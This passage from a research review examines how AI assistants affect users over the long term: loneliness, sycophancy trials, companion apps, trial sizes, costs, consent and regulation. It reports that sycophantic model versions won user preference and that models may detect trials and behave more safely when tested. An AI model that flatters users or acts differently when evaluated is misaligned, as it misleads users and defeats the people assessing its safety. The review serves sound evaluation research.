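| Rating oneself above the average person | Start and end | 0.06 SD higher (null result) |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | Start and end | 0.11 SD higher (null result) |

A developer who looked only at the first row, or who let users choose, would release the sycophantic version. In a separate study, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely than the other participants to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

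The later outcomes are less favourable to the sycophantic version, but the evidence of harm is weak. Preference for the assistant's advice measures something close to in-session satisfaction, because people who like an assistant will want to ask it again. Whether that is bad for them depends on the advice. The sycophantic version's advice was probably somewhat worse, since a content analysis found it more self-focused and less considerate of others.

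Lower satisfaction with social life is a more worrying result because it concerns life away from the assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, not as one of their four main outcomes. They think people were comparing their friends with an assistant that made them feel understood without any effort. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The neutral version may instead have raised satisfaction while the sycophantic one left it unchanged. Comparison with the group without AI can't show which happened, because that group took only the first and last surveys.

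Time spent with other people, the measure closest to a hard endpoint, hardly differed. Humility hardly differed either, and that null result is fairly informative because the reported figures imply an interval of only about 0.1 SD either way. The null result for feeling understood by other people is weaker evidence, because the data are consistent with a fall of about 0.2 SD.

The phrase "more effortful" in the paper's title comes from a different study. After one conversation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version, 592 people predicted how hard it would be to get a friend, partner or relative to understand the same problem. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected it to take slightly more effort (0.18 SD). Nobody checked whether people who went on to have that conversation found it harder.

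### Voice, text and what people talk about

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Some used text, some a neutral voice and some a more engaging voice. Within each group, the researchers had some people hold personal conversations (for example, about what they were most grateful for), some hold impersonal ones (for example, about whether remote work makes companies more productive), and some talk about whatever they liked. That made nine groups of about 109 people each.

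The four outcomes were loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. The revised paper reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of them. The conditions did change the conversations, but any effect on the four outcomes was too small for the trial to detect. With about 330 people using each mode, a simple comparison of final scores would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 SD. Adjusting for people's starting scores would have made the trial more sensitive.

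The result that drew attention was that people who chose to use the chatbot more, in whatever condition, did worse by the end. This finding is not causal, because the researchers assigned the mode and topic at random but let people decide how long to talk. A break-up in the second week, for example, could lead someone both to talk to ChatGPT more and to finish the month lonelier. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint statement with the MIT team, acknowledges that the link between long daily use and worse outcomes is a correlation.

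The same statement reports that voice was associated with better well-being in brief use and worse well-being in prolonged use. Although the researchers assigned voice, participants chose how long to talk, so the comparison between brief and prolonged use has the same weakness.

Critics objected to how the paper's first version, from March 2025, presented the link with heavy use, which the press had reported as a sign that ChatGPT might make frequent users lonelier. They argued that loneliness was more likely to lead people to the chatbot than to result from using it, especially as participants averaged only about five minutes a day. They also pointed out that the effects were tiny, and that the group free to discuss anything made a poor baseline because its conversations could be personal or impersonal.

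These are mostly good points, but one of the critics' arguments fails because the analysis adjusted for loneliness at the start. They imagined a very lonely participant who improves a great deal over the month but still ends it lonelier than most, and suggested that the analysis would count his heavy use as harmful. The adjustment would in effect compare him with people who began just as lonely, so his improvement would count in the chatbot's favour. The adjustment can't correct for trouble that begins during the month, or for loneliness that the first questionnaire measured badly.

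The critics instead emphasised that participants were, on average, less lonely after four weeks. This doesn't show that ChatGPT reduced loneliness either, because everyone in the trial used it. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness also fell among people who didn't use a chatbot. To learn what heavy use does, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use ChatGPT, for example by limiting some to 5 minutes a day and others to 30.

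### A month with a warmer model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how hard the assistant tried to form a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking assistant jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had its own experiences and shows a personal interest in the user.

The researchers produced this behaviour with a steering vector rather than written instructions. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to these representations partway through the model. The researchers trained one for Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model from Meta. Adding the vector made the model's replies more relationship-seeking, and subtracting it made them colder and more formal. The researchers created five versions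 of the model, much like five doses of a drug, by adding all or half of the vector, subtracting all or half of it, or leaving it out.

The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. Participants were asked to talk with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional matters or British politics, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier chats. About 91% of those who started stayed to the end, with no difference in dropout between versions.

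In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. People did not find the relationship-seeking versions clearly more helpful at any stage. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers use in training overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour later.

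Yet a longer test of ratings would not have changed the developer's decision, since users still rated the relationship-seeking versions higher after a month. The health outcomes are more informative. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being into a score for emotional health, and questionnaires on loneliness and social ties into a score for social health. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health was 0.00 SD (interval -0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was 0.04 SD in favour of the relationship-seeking versions (-0.02 to 0.10). These null results are much more precise than those of the smaller trials, and they make either a useful benefit or a serious harm to the average person over a month unlikely.

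People did become more attached to the relationship-seeking versions. On 100-point scales, they were 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended and 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Being sad that something pleasant has ended is not a harm in itself. The researchers were more concerned about the 23% of participants whose sadness at parting grew while their liking for the assistant fell. They estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one would lead one more person to show this pattern. But each person reported their sadness only four times, so many would fit the pattern by chance, and nobody knows whether it leads to problems later.

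People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly lower emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD (0.01 to 0.11). This gives some support to the idea, raised by the French trial, that dwelling on problems every day causes some of the harm. It is consistent with the null result of Fang and colleagues, whose trial was too small to detect a difference of that size.

### What a head-to-head trial needs

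The model has to stay the same until the last survey. If a company updates its assistant halfway through, each group will have used a mixture of the old and new versions. To avoid this, Ibrahim and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-4o, and Kirk and colleagues ran an open model themselves. A fixed model may be obsolete by the time the results come out, so a finding about a behaviour, such as agreeing too readily, is more useful than a finding about one release. Someone would still have to check that the finding holds for newer models.

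The versions should also differ in only one behaviour, which is hard to arrange. Over a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used, Kirk's steering vector raised the model's score on a test of sycophancy from 37% to 89%, so some of what people liked in the warmer versions may have been flattery. Users can also undo written instructions. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different style midway through a chat, models that followed written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. In a long trial, users could unintentionally make two prompted versions more alike. A developer can still choose between two complete releases that differ in more than one behaviour, but won't learn why one was better.

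Choosing the main outcome in advance matters even more here than in a trial of AI against no AI, because the true differences are small and a chance result can easily be mistaken for one. Ibrahim and colleagues registered four main outcomes, and the sycophantic version clearly differed from the neutral one on only one of them, the preference for AI advice. If they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have picked social satisfaction and reported a stronger case for harm.

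Trials also need far more people to detect small differences. A trial needs about 70 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.47 SD benefit of Kuta and colleagues' therapy chatbot over no intervention. It needs about 17,400 per group to have the same chance of detecting the chatbot's 0.03 SD difference from ChatGPT, and about 6,300 per group for the gain of about 0.05 SD from personalised advice in Luettgau and colleagues' trial.

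Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by adjusting for people's scores at the start. If those scores correlate at 0.7 with scores at the end, the adjustment cuts the required number roughly in half. They can also test several changes on the same people. Kirk and colleagues did this by assigning warmth, topic and memory independently, so each of the three comparisons used most or all of the sample.

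A developer may only want to know whether a new version is worse than the old one by more than some margin. The developer has to set this margin before the trial, and it is hard to choose because a difference too small for any individual to notice can still affect many people. Suppose 10% of an assistant's users score above the threshold for depression, scores follow a bell curve, and a new version raises everyone's score by 0.05 standard deviations. The share above the threshold would rise to about 10.9%, or roughly 900,000 more people among 100 million users.

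## Users followed for months or years without random assignment

None of the trials of general assistants described so far followed people for a year. The trials that lasted that long tested specialised tools, such as the Rosie chatbot and the Khanmigo tutor. Researchers have studied longer use that people choose for themselves by surveying the same users repeatedly or analysing what they wrote online. Three such studies covered a year or more. All three looked at people who use chatbots for company, and linked this use to somewhat more loneliness or lower well-being. But lonely people are more likely to seek out a chatbot, so the same link could appear even if chatbots had no effect.

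### Why users would look lonelier anyway

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 adults are lonely. A chatbot is used for company by 100 of the lonely adults and 100 of the other 800, and it has no effect on loneliness. A survey would still find that 50% of users are lonely (100 of 200), compared with 12.5% of non-users (100 of 800).

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* reports a single survey of 20,847 people, in which daily AI users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. AI may have made some of them depressed, or depressed people may use it more, and we can't distinguish these explanations with one survey.

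Surveying the same people again a year later lets researchers compare users and non-users who were equally lonely at the start. Suppose 40% of lonely people recover during the year, whether or not they use a chatbot. Then 60 of the 100 lonely users and 60 of the 100 lonely non-users are still lonely, and the false difference between users and non-users disappears.

But a second survey doesn't correct for events during the year. Of the 700 people who were neither lonely nor using a chatbot at the start, 70 go through a break-up and become lonely, and 35 of those turn to a chatbot. Another 35 people who aren't lonely try one out of curiosity. By the end, 35 of the 70 new users are lonely (50%), compared with 35 of the 630 who never started (about 6%). This gap appears even though everyone in the comparison began the year in the same state and the chatbot had no effect on loneliness.

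### Four surveys in one year

More frequent surveys can show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn used them in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), they surveyed 2,149 adults up to four times over 12 months, at four-month intervals. Half lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

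People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after the increase. Folk told 404 Media that the effect was small and about the same size in both directions. He avoided calling it a spiral, because something else in people's lives could be changing both their isolation and their chatbot use.

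Isolation was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but more use did not clearly predict less connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that the broader measure reflects people's stable view of themselves, which chatbot use would be slow to change. That is plausible, but the harm appeared on only one of two measures, in analyses that Folk and Dunn call exploratory, so it could also be due to chance.

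The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger, since the link appeared on both measures. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a similar study of Chinese adolescents, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events. After a break-up, people felt less connected but did not use chatbots more, so the break-ups in the example above probably don't explain this result. A list of events is less likely to capture slower changes, such as an illness or friends drifting away. Only 979 people (46%) completed all four surveys.

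### A year on Character.AI

Character.AI is an app where people chat with invented personas, from fictional characters to romantic partners. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who had used it for more than a month, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The researchers measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. They scored well-being with six questions on matters such as life satisfaction, loneliness and support from others.

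By the second survey, 108 of the 439 users had stopped using the chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their relationship with the chatbots as companionship rose from 173 to 217. A trial that asks people to chat every day for a few weeks can't show who would have quit, or what the others would have ended up using the chatbot for.

Among people who started the year with similar use and well-being, those whose use was one standard deviation (SD) more intensive at the second survey, a year later, scored 0.08 SD lower on well-being at that point (interval 0.01 to 0.14). The links for companionship and confiding were slightly weaker. Heavy use at the start had no clear link of its own to well-being a year later.

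Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced human contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and well-being, but their figures suggest it plays a smaller role. Human contact accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.08 SD. The remaining 0.06 could be due to chance, but it is most of the link.

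The timing of the measurements is a bigger problem. The researchers asked about time spent with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether people saw less of their friends before or after they came to rely on Character.AI. When they replaced use at the second survey with simulated figures for use earlier in the year, the link stayed negative but weakened as the simulated figures moved closer to people's use at the start. Recent use may matter more than earlier use, but the same pattern would appear if trouble during the year had led people both to use chatbots and to feel worse.

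### Losing 63% of the participants

Nearly 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them, so most of the missing participants had not refused to take part again. But people may leave a paid survey site because they have found a job, become busier or fallen ill, any of which could affect their well-being.

Character.AI users who had higher well-being at the start were less likely to return for the second survey, as were heavier users. Comparing the simple averages is therefore misleading. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who returned, so part of the drop probably reflects who left.

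Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction to account for people who did not return. They first used each person's first survey and the number of tasks they had completed on Prolific to estimate their chance of returning. They then added a term to each analysis that is largest for people who returned despite a low estimated chance. If these people differ from those who were likely to return, the difference gives a clue about the people who left.

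For well-being, the correction term was close to zero, so there was no sign that attrition had distorted the result. But returning participants who most resembled the dropouts spent more time with other people, so the remaining group was probably less sociable than the one recruited.

The correction works well only if the number of tasks completed affects who returns but has no other connection to people's well-being or social lives. That is doubtful, since someone who does thousands of online tasks may be out of work or at home alone. If many of the heavy users who left had made new friends and lost interest in both Prolific and Character.AI, the heavy users who remained would look worse off than heavy users in general, and the correction could fail to remove this bias. If many of those who left were instead in crisis, the true link would be stronger than the one the researchers found. A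 link of 0.08 SD is so small that even a modest bias could create it or hide a larger one.

### Two years of Reddit posts

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Aalto University in Finland, used public Reddit posts rather than survey answers. It covered the posts of 1,984 users of the companion app Replika, from one year before to one year after each person first posted in a Replika forum.

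The study of Replika users had three comparison groups: 5,849 people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini; 5,657 who posted in forums about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant; and 6,770 who posted about films or cute animals but not about AI. The researchers compared Replika users with people who had posted in similar ways beforehand, including how often they showed signs of distress. They then compared how much each group had changed, which removes the effect of constant differences between the groups.

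Software trained on posts from forums about loneliness, depression, anxiety and suicide was used to detect posts with similar language. The table shows how many percentage points more the share of such posts rose among Replika users than in each comparison group.

| Sign of distress | General chatbot users | Voice assistant users | No posts about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
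| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Anxiety | 0.68 | 0.28 (null result) | 0.54 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

The results are fairly consistent across the three groups, but they concern what people write, which may differ from how they feel. Each person's later posts could include those in Replika forums, where people often discuss loneliness, so some of the rise may come from having found a place to talk about it. Yuan and colleagues also mention that Replika's abrupt removal of erotic role-play distressed many users. The removal came in early 2023, near the start of the study period, and may have led some people to post in a Replika forum for the first time.

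Matching people on the previous year also does not account for whatever made them try Replika when they did. The researchers interviewed 18 companion app users, who often said they had started during loneliness, grief or the end of a relationship, according to *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT. Someone who installs Replika a week after their partner dies may have had an ordinary year until then. HIIT calls the study one of the first causal examinations of its kind, but Yuan and colleagues write that it cannot establish true causality.

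The interviews also suggest that an average could hide opposite effects on different users. One man rehearsed a conversation with a friend by talking to a character who resembled her, while a woman said she no longer saw the need for friends because Replika was enough. Rehearsal has some support from an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, in which people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it than people who used AI for something unrelated.

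### How this fits with the trials

These studies agree with the French trial, in which a month of personal conversations with AI left people lonelier, and with the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which two weeks without AI left people slightly less lonely. But they add little evidence that chatbots cause loneliness, because self-selection would make chatbot users look lonelier even if chatbots were harmless. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, for example, loneliness was linked to how much people chose to use ChatGPT, but not to anything the researchers assigned.

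Studies without random assignment can sometimes establish cause. They showed that smoking causes lung cancer, partly because smokers developed the disease at ten or more times the rate of non-smokers, a gap too large for any plausible hidden difference between the groups to explain. Outcomes differ far less between chatbot users and other people, so ordinary differences in their lives could explain the gap.

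These studies are most useful for finding harms too slow or too rare for a typical trial to detect. A month-long trial with a few hundred people would almost certainly miss a rise in suicidal thoughts of the size the Reddit posts suggest. The possibility is serious enough to test, even though the evidence for it is weak.

Yuan and colleagues consider it impractical and unethical to randomly assign people to use a companion app. Guingrich and Graziano did assign people to use Replika for three weeks, but a year would be much harder to justify. Researchers could instead study people who already use such an app. Yuan and colleagues suggest that apps prompt heavy users to take a break and call a friend. An app could show these prompts to a random half of its users, and researchers could ask both halves every few months how much time they spend with other people and how they feel. If companion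 apps harm people by replacing human contact, users who get the prompts should spend more time with other people and then feel better. Severely lonely users would be especially important to include, because Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help them.

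## What long-term trials cost, how long they take and who could run them

Showing break prompts to a random half of a companion chatbot app's heavy users could reveal more about whether such chatbots isolate people than another survey would. But someone would have to pay for the experiment, and the app's owner would have to agree to it. The cost depends mostly on how many people must take part and for how long.

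### How many people a trial needs

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as a hospital admission, this formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the rates of the outcome in the two groups. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5% and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power).

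Suppose an assistant lowers treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%. The sum in brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0148, or 0.0344, and the squared difference is 0.000025, so each group needs about 10,800 people. Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a fall twice as large, from 2% to 1%, in the Penda trial in Kenya. By the same formula, that takes only about 2,300 people per group, about a fifth as many.

The formula applies only when patients' results are independent, but a clinician's habits affect all of that clinician's patients. If researchers randomly assign clinicians, they have to multiply the required number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the within-clinician correlation, a measure of how alike those patients' results are. Officers in the Penda trial had about 94 patients each. With a correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is 1.93 and each trial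 group needs about 20,800 patients.

The trial would need more clinicians, about 440 in all if each saw 94 patients. Running it for longer at the same clinics wouldn't be enough. Penda had about 51 officers in each group, and with a correlation of 0.01, even an unlimited number of their patients would provide only as much information as 5,100 independent ones (51 ÷ 0.01). When people use an assistant on their own, researchers can usually assign individuals and avoid this increase in sample size.

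### What a trial with no bad cases can rule out

A trial may record no cases of a rare harm even when the risk isn't zero. If a harm affects a share p of users, the chance that n people all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on the risk is the p that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3 ÷ n.

The British trial of personal advice by Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 participants. Even if none of them had suffered a particular harm, such as a suicide attempt, the true rate of that harm could still have been as high as about 1 in 770. For an assistant with a billion users, that would be about 1.3 million people. Lowering that upper limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 participants with no cases.

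This calculation also assumes that participants face the same risk as everyone else. Trials often exclude the people most at risk, and the model may behave differently during a trial, because language models can sometimes distinguish a test from ordinary use. If a model detected the trial from the assigned topics, for example, and gave safer answers as a result, the absence of harm in the trial would be no evidence about ordinary use. Adding participants would only make the estimate of the wrong rate more precise. The best protection is to study people's own conversations in the ordinary app, with nothing in the text to show which group each person is in.

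### Results about an older model

AI companies replace their models quickly, so by the time a trial's results come out, few people may still use the model it tested. The table shows this delay for four studies that tested OpenAI models.

| Study | Model tested | Fieldwork | First public results | Newer OpenAI models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otis and colleagues, Kenyan businesses | GPT-4 | Five months in 2023 | December 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo |
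| Bastani and colleagues, Turkish school | GPT-4 | Autumn 2023 | July 2024 | GPT-4o |
| Korom and colleagues, Penda quality study | GPT-4o | Eleven weeks in early 2025 | July 2025 | o3 and GPT-4.1 |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Penda trial | GPT-4o | April to July 2025 | June 2026 | GPT-5 and its successors |

OpenAI released GPT-5 about three weeks after the Penda trial enrolled its last patient. Follow-up lasted only 14 days, so most of the delay before publication came afterwards. Analysis and writing took about five months, and peer review took nearly six (the journal received the paper in December 2025 and accepted it in June 2026). Otis and colleagues avoided much of this wait by releasing a draft, but some of their estimates later changed.

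Results like these are arguably out of date by the time they are published, since nobody has to decide whether to adopt last year's model. Agweyu and colleagues partly agree, calling their findings a "temporal benchmark" and expecting newer models to reason better. A year of follow-up would make the problem worse. But Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* that shorter trials can mislead too, because excitement about a new tool can distort early results and people change how they use it as they learn.

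The objection is strongest for results that depend on how often the model is right. A trial of GPT-4o can't show how many diagnostic errors a better model would prevent. The objection is weaker for effects that come from people's habits, such as copying homework answers or asking an assistant instead of a friend. A more accurate model might strengthen these effects, because students have less reason to check answers that are nearly always right.

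### How a trial can outlast its model

Researchers can study a behaviour that recurs across models, such as excessive agreement, and include several models in the same trial. Limbic, a company that makes AI therapy software, tested several models in one randomized experiment, published in March 2026. Its software screens each message, writes instructions for a language model, and checks the reply before the patient hears it. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, reports that Limbic tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 with and without this software. The quality of the therapy varied between the models on their own but was similar when they ran with the software.

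That suggests a finding about the software might hold even if the model changes. However, the 227 participants each had a single session, and clinicians rated the transcripts. Patients' recovery over several months could still depend on the model.

Another option is a standing trial, which medical researchers call a platform trial. Researchers get approval, design the surveys and set up recruitment once, then keep the trial running as they add new versions of an assistant and drop old ones. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested a series of Covid treatments this way, and within about three months of starting it found that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths. In a trial of assistants, each new participant would be randomly assigned to one of the current versions or to a shared comparison group. Researchers would have to compare people who joined at the same time, because users in 2028 may have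 different habits from users in 2026.

A twelve-month result would still take twelve months for each version. But after testing several versions, researchers would know how much the results usually change from one version to the next, and so how far to trust an old result for a new version.

Researchers can publish early outcomes while follow-up continues, such as missed work at three months and employment at a year. They should fix the reporting dates in advance, because checking repeatedly until a difference appears makes a false positive more likely. Publicity about early results could also change how participants behave for the rest of the trial.

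### What trials have cost

The AI can be a tiny part of a trial's budget. Running GPT-4o in the Penda trial cost about 4 cents per patient, or less than $200 for the whole assistant group. The trial also needed research assistants to screen 17,626 patients and phone those who enrolled, and doctors to review the events and notes.

Grants give a better idea of the full cost. The Gates Foundation's *Ecole Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne* (2024) records a $6,133,140 award to the Swiss university to evaluate language models that support clinical decisions in five African countries. The grant runs for 35 months from November 2024, so the work may not finish until late 2027. A much smaller study of a similar tool in Nigerian primary care received $220,123 for nine months, according to the Gates Foundation's *eHealth Africa* (2024).

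The main trials behind new US drug approvals had an estimated median cost of $19 million, about three times the Swiss university's grant, according to *Estimated Costs of Pivotal Trials for Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Moore, Zhang and colleagues, 2018).

Some trial designs become expensive as they get longer. Zhao and colleagues paid Americans $80 each to give up AI for two weeks. At that rate, a year without AI would cost $2,080 per person, or about $640,000 for a group of 306, before any other expense. Many people would probably want a higher rate to give it up for that long.

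### Cheaper designs

Companies often release a new feature to a few users at a time. If they choose the order at random, the users still waiting can serve as a comparison group at little extra cost. Researchers can do the same with clinics or schools. GeekWire (2026) reports that the Gates Foundation and OpenAI have committed $50 million to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics. A programme like this could become a large trial if the clinics started in random order and researchers recorded the same outcomes at those still waiting. The comparison would end, though, once every clinic had the tool.

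A holdout group lasts longer, because the company keeps a small random share of users on the old version for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes similar long experiments that Google used to study advertising. Some users saw more or worse advertisements than others for a long period. Google then showed both groups the same advertisements, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier.

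People who had seen worse ads had learned to ignore them. Showing more ads raised revenue at first but taught users to click less. Partly because of this research, Google halved the number of ads it showed on mobile searches. Clicks matter to Google but are not a hard endpoint for its users. The same design could still test whether months with one version of an assistant left people lonelier or less able to work alone.

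A company with 100 million users could keep 1% of them on an old model, giving it a comparison group of a million people, enough to study even fairly rare harms. It would have to keep the old model running, and some of these users might leave for a competitor. Measuring long-term outcomes is a bigger problem, because the company's logs mainly record what people do in the app. Mitchell and colleagues note that private companies own most long-term data on ordinary chatbot use, while the outcomes that matter most are usually in records held by others.

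Linking trial participants to existing records can be very cheap where those records are good. In the TASTE trial in Scandinavia, doctors randomly assigned 7,244 heart attack patients to one of two procedures and used national registries to find out who had died. In a 2013 commentary, Lauer and D'Agostino put the cost at about $300,000, or $50 per patient. Researchers could similarly use records to track the exam results, earnings or hospital admissions of people who use an assistant. These records would not measure loneliness, and researchers would need to identify each user, which many users would not want.

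### Consent

The Penda investigators asked patients and clinical officers for written consent. They told patients that an AI tool would help clinicians, and only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

Holdouts are harder because users may never know they are in one. In 2014, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported that Facebook had changed the emotional content of 689,003 people's news feeds for a week to see whether it affected their mood. The researchers treated acceptance of the site's terms as consent, which caused a public outcry.

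Comparing two versions that a company would have released anyway seems acceptable without a separate consent form, as long as neither is known to be harmful. Linking private conversations to medical records seems to require separate consent. For long studies, Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets people change their permissions during the study. For example, a person might agree to surveys at first and to record linkage later. But people who agree may differ from those who refuse, so asking for permission can make the results less representative.

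Participants' consent doesn't determine how long researchers may withhold an improvement from them. If the new version handles suicidal users more safely, the company should give that improvement to the holdout group immediately, even though this would weaken the comparison.

### Who requires such trials, and who pays for them

Drug companies pay for trials because they can't sell a new drug without them, but makers of general assistants face no such requirement. The FDA regulates software intended to diagnose or treat an illness, and its digital health advisers left general chatbots out of their November 2025 discussion of generative AI for mental health.

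The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that members wanted trials of medical products to use stronger comparators than a waiting list and to measure outcomes beyond the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, including how well people function in daily life. They also wanted long-term safety data before such products were sold without a prescription, and large trials in young people before that age group used them. The committee's advice does not bind the agency. Mondaq's *The AI Chatbot Is In* reports that FDA speakers proposed double-blind, placebo-controlled trials, though it would be hard to design a placebo chatbot that users could not recognise.

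The FDA's more recent plans seem less strict. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no requirements. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering a mix of benchmark tests and clinical checks, and a study following new patients may not always be necessary. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, suggests that formal guidance could still be several steps away.

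The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* already works roughly this way. It lets selected makers offer certain products before authorization, through a programme run by Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. The pilot covers depression and anxiety as well as physical conditions. Makers must collect data on patients' outcomes, share it with the FDA and eventually apply for authorization. The agency suggests that they submit performance goals and a plan for analysing outcomes, but its list does not mention a comparison group. Without one, a maker could mistake ordinary recovery for a benefit of its product, as happens with Therabot's 51% figure. Makers may also ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review.

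Limbic's Unpacked gives therapy by phone to Medicare patients with depression and is on the market through this pilot. Clinicians supervise it, and it excludes people with suicidal thoughts. In Limbic's published experiment, therapy sessions run by its software scored higher than sessions with human therapists, but the experiment did not measure whether patients recovered. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker from an app maker, reports that none of the 1,614 AI devices the FDA had authorized as of September 2026 was a generative AI product for mental health.

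Medicare may give companies a financial reason to measure recovery. *Staying on TEMPO*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes how the programme ties payment to patients' outcomes. An insurer that pays for results has good reason to ask whether the product caused them, and could insist on a randomised comparison.

Charitable funders have made the clearest commitment to evaluation. According to a listing on Granted AI, a grant search site, the Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome have offered to fund evaluations of AI tools in primary and community care in poorer countries, with up to $1 million or $3 million per project, depending on the type. The money is for tools that support clinical decisions, so it would not pay for a trial of how a general assistant affects its users' friendships or finances.

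AI companies have taken part in trials of their own products, including OpenAI's four-week study with MIT and Google's school trial in Sierra Leone. They have the users and the money to run much longer trials, but they also have a stake in the results. A company could assign users to versions at random while an independent team chose the main outcome in advance, collected the data and kept the right to publish. In its discussion paper, the FDA considers a similar role for outside organizations in testing medical products.

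## Predicting long-term outcomes from short-term measures

A company that pays for year-long trials still could not run one for every change to its assistant. Online platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes a workshop with experts from 15 platforms. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. But a few long trials could make the short ones more useful by showing which short-term measures predict important long-term outcomes.

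### Why a good predictor can mislead

Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant to look for work, and half of them are well prepared. The prepared users ask clearer questions, so 80% of them give the assistant a thumbs-up, and 60% find a job within six months. Among the unprepared users, 40% give a thumbs-up and 20% find a job. Within each half, people who give a thumbs-up are no more likely to find a job than people who don't.

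In total, 600 people give a thumbs-up, and 280 of them (47%) find a job. Of the other 400, 120 (30%) find one, so a thumbs-up predicts employment.

The company then makes the assistant more flattering. Now 90% of each half give a thumbs-up, but the number of people who find jobs stays at 400. An analyst who relied on the old pattern would expect about 450 (47% of the 900 people who gave a thumbs-up plus 30% of the 100 who didn't).

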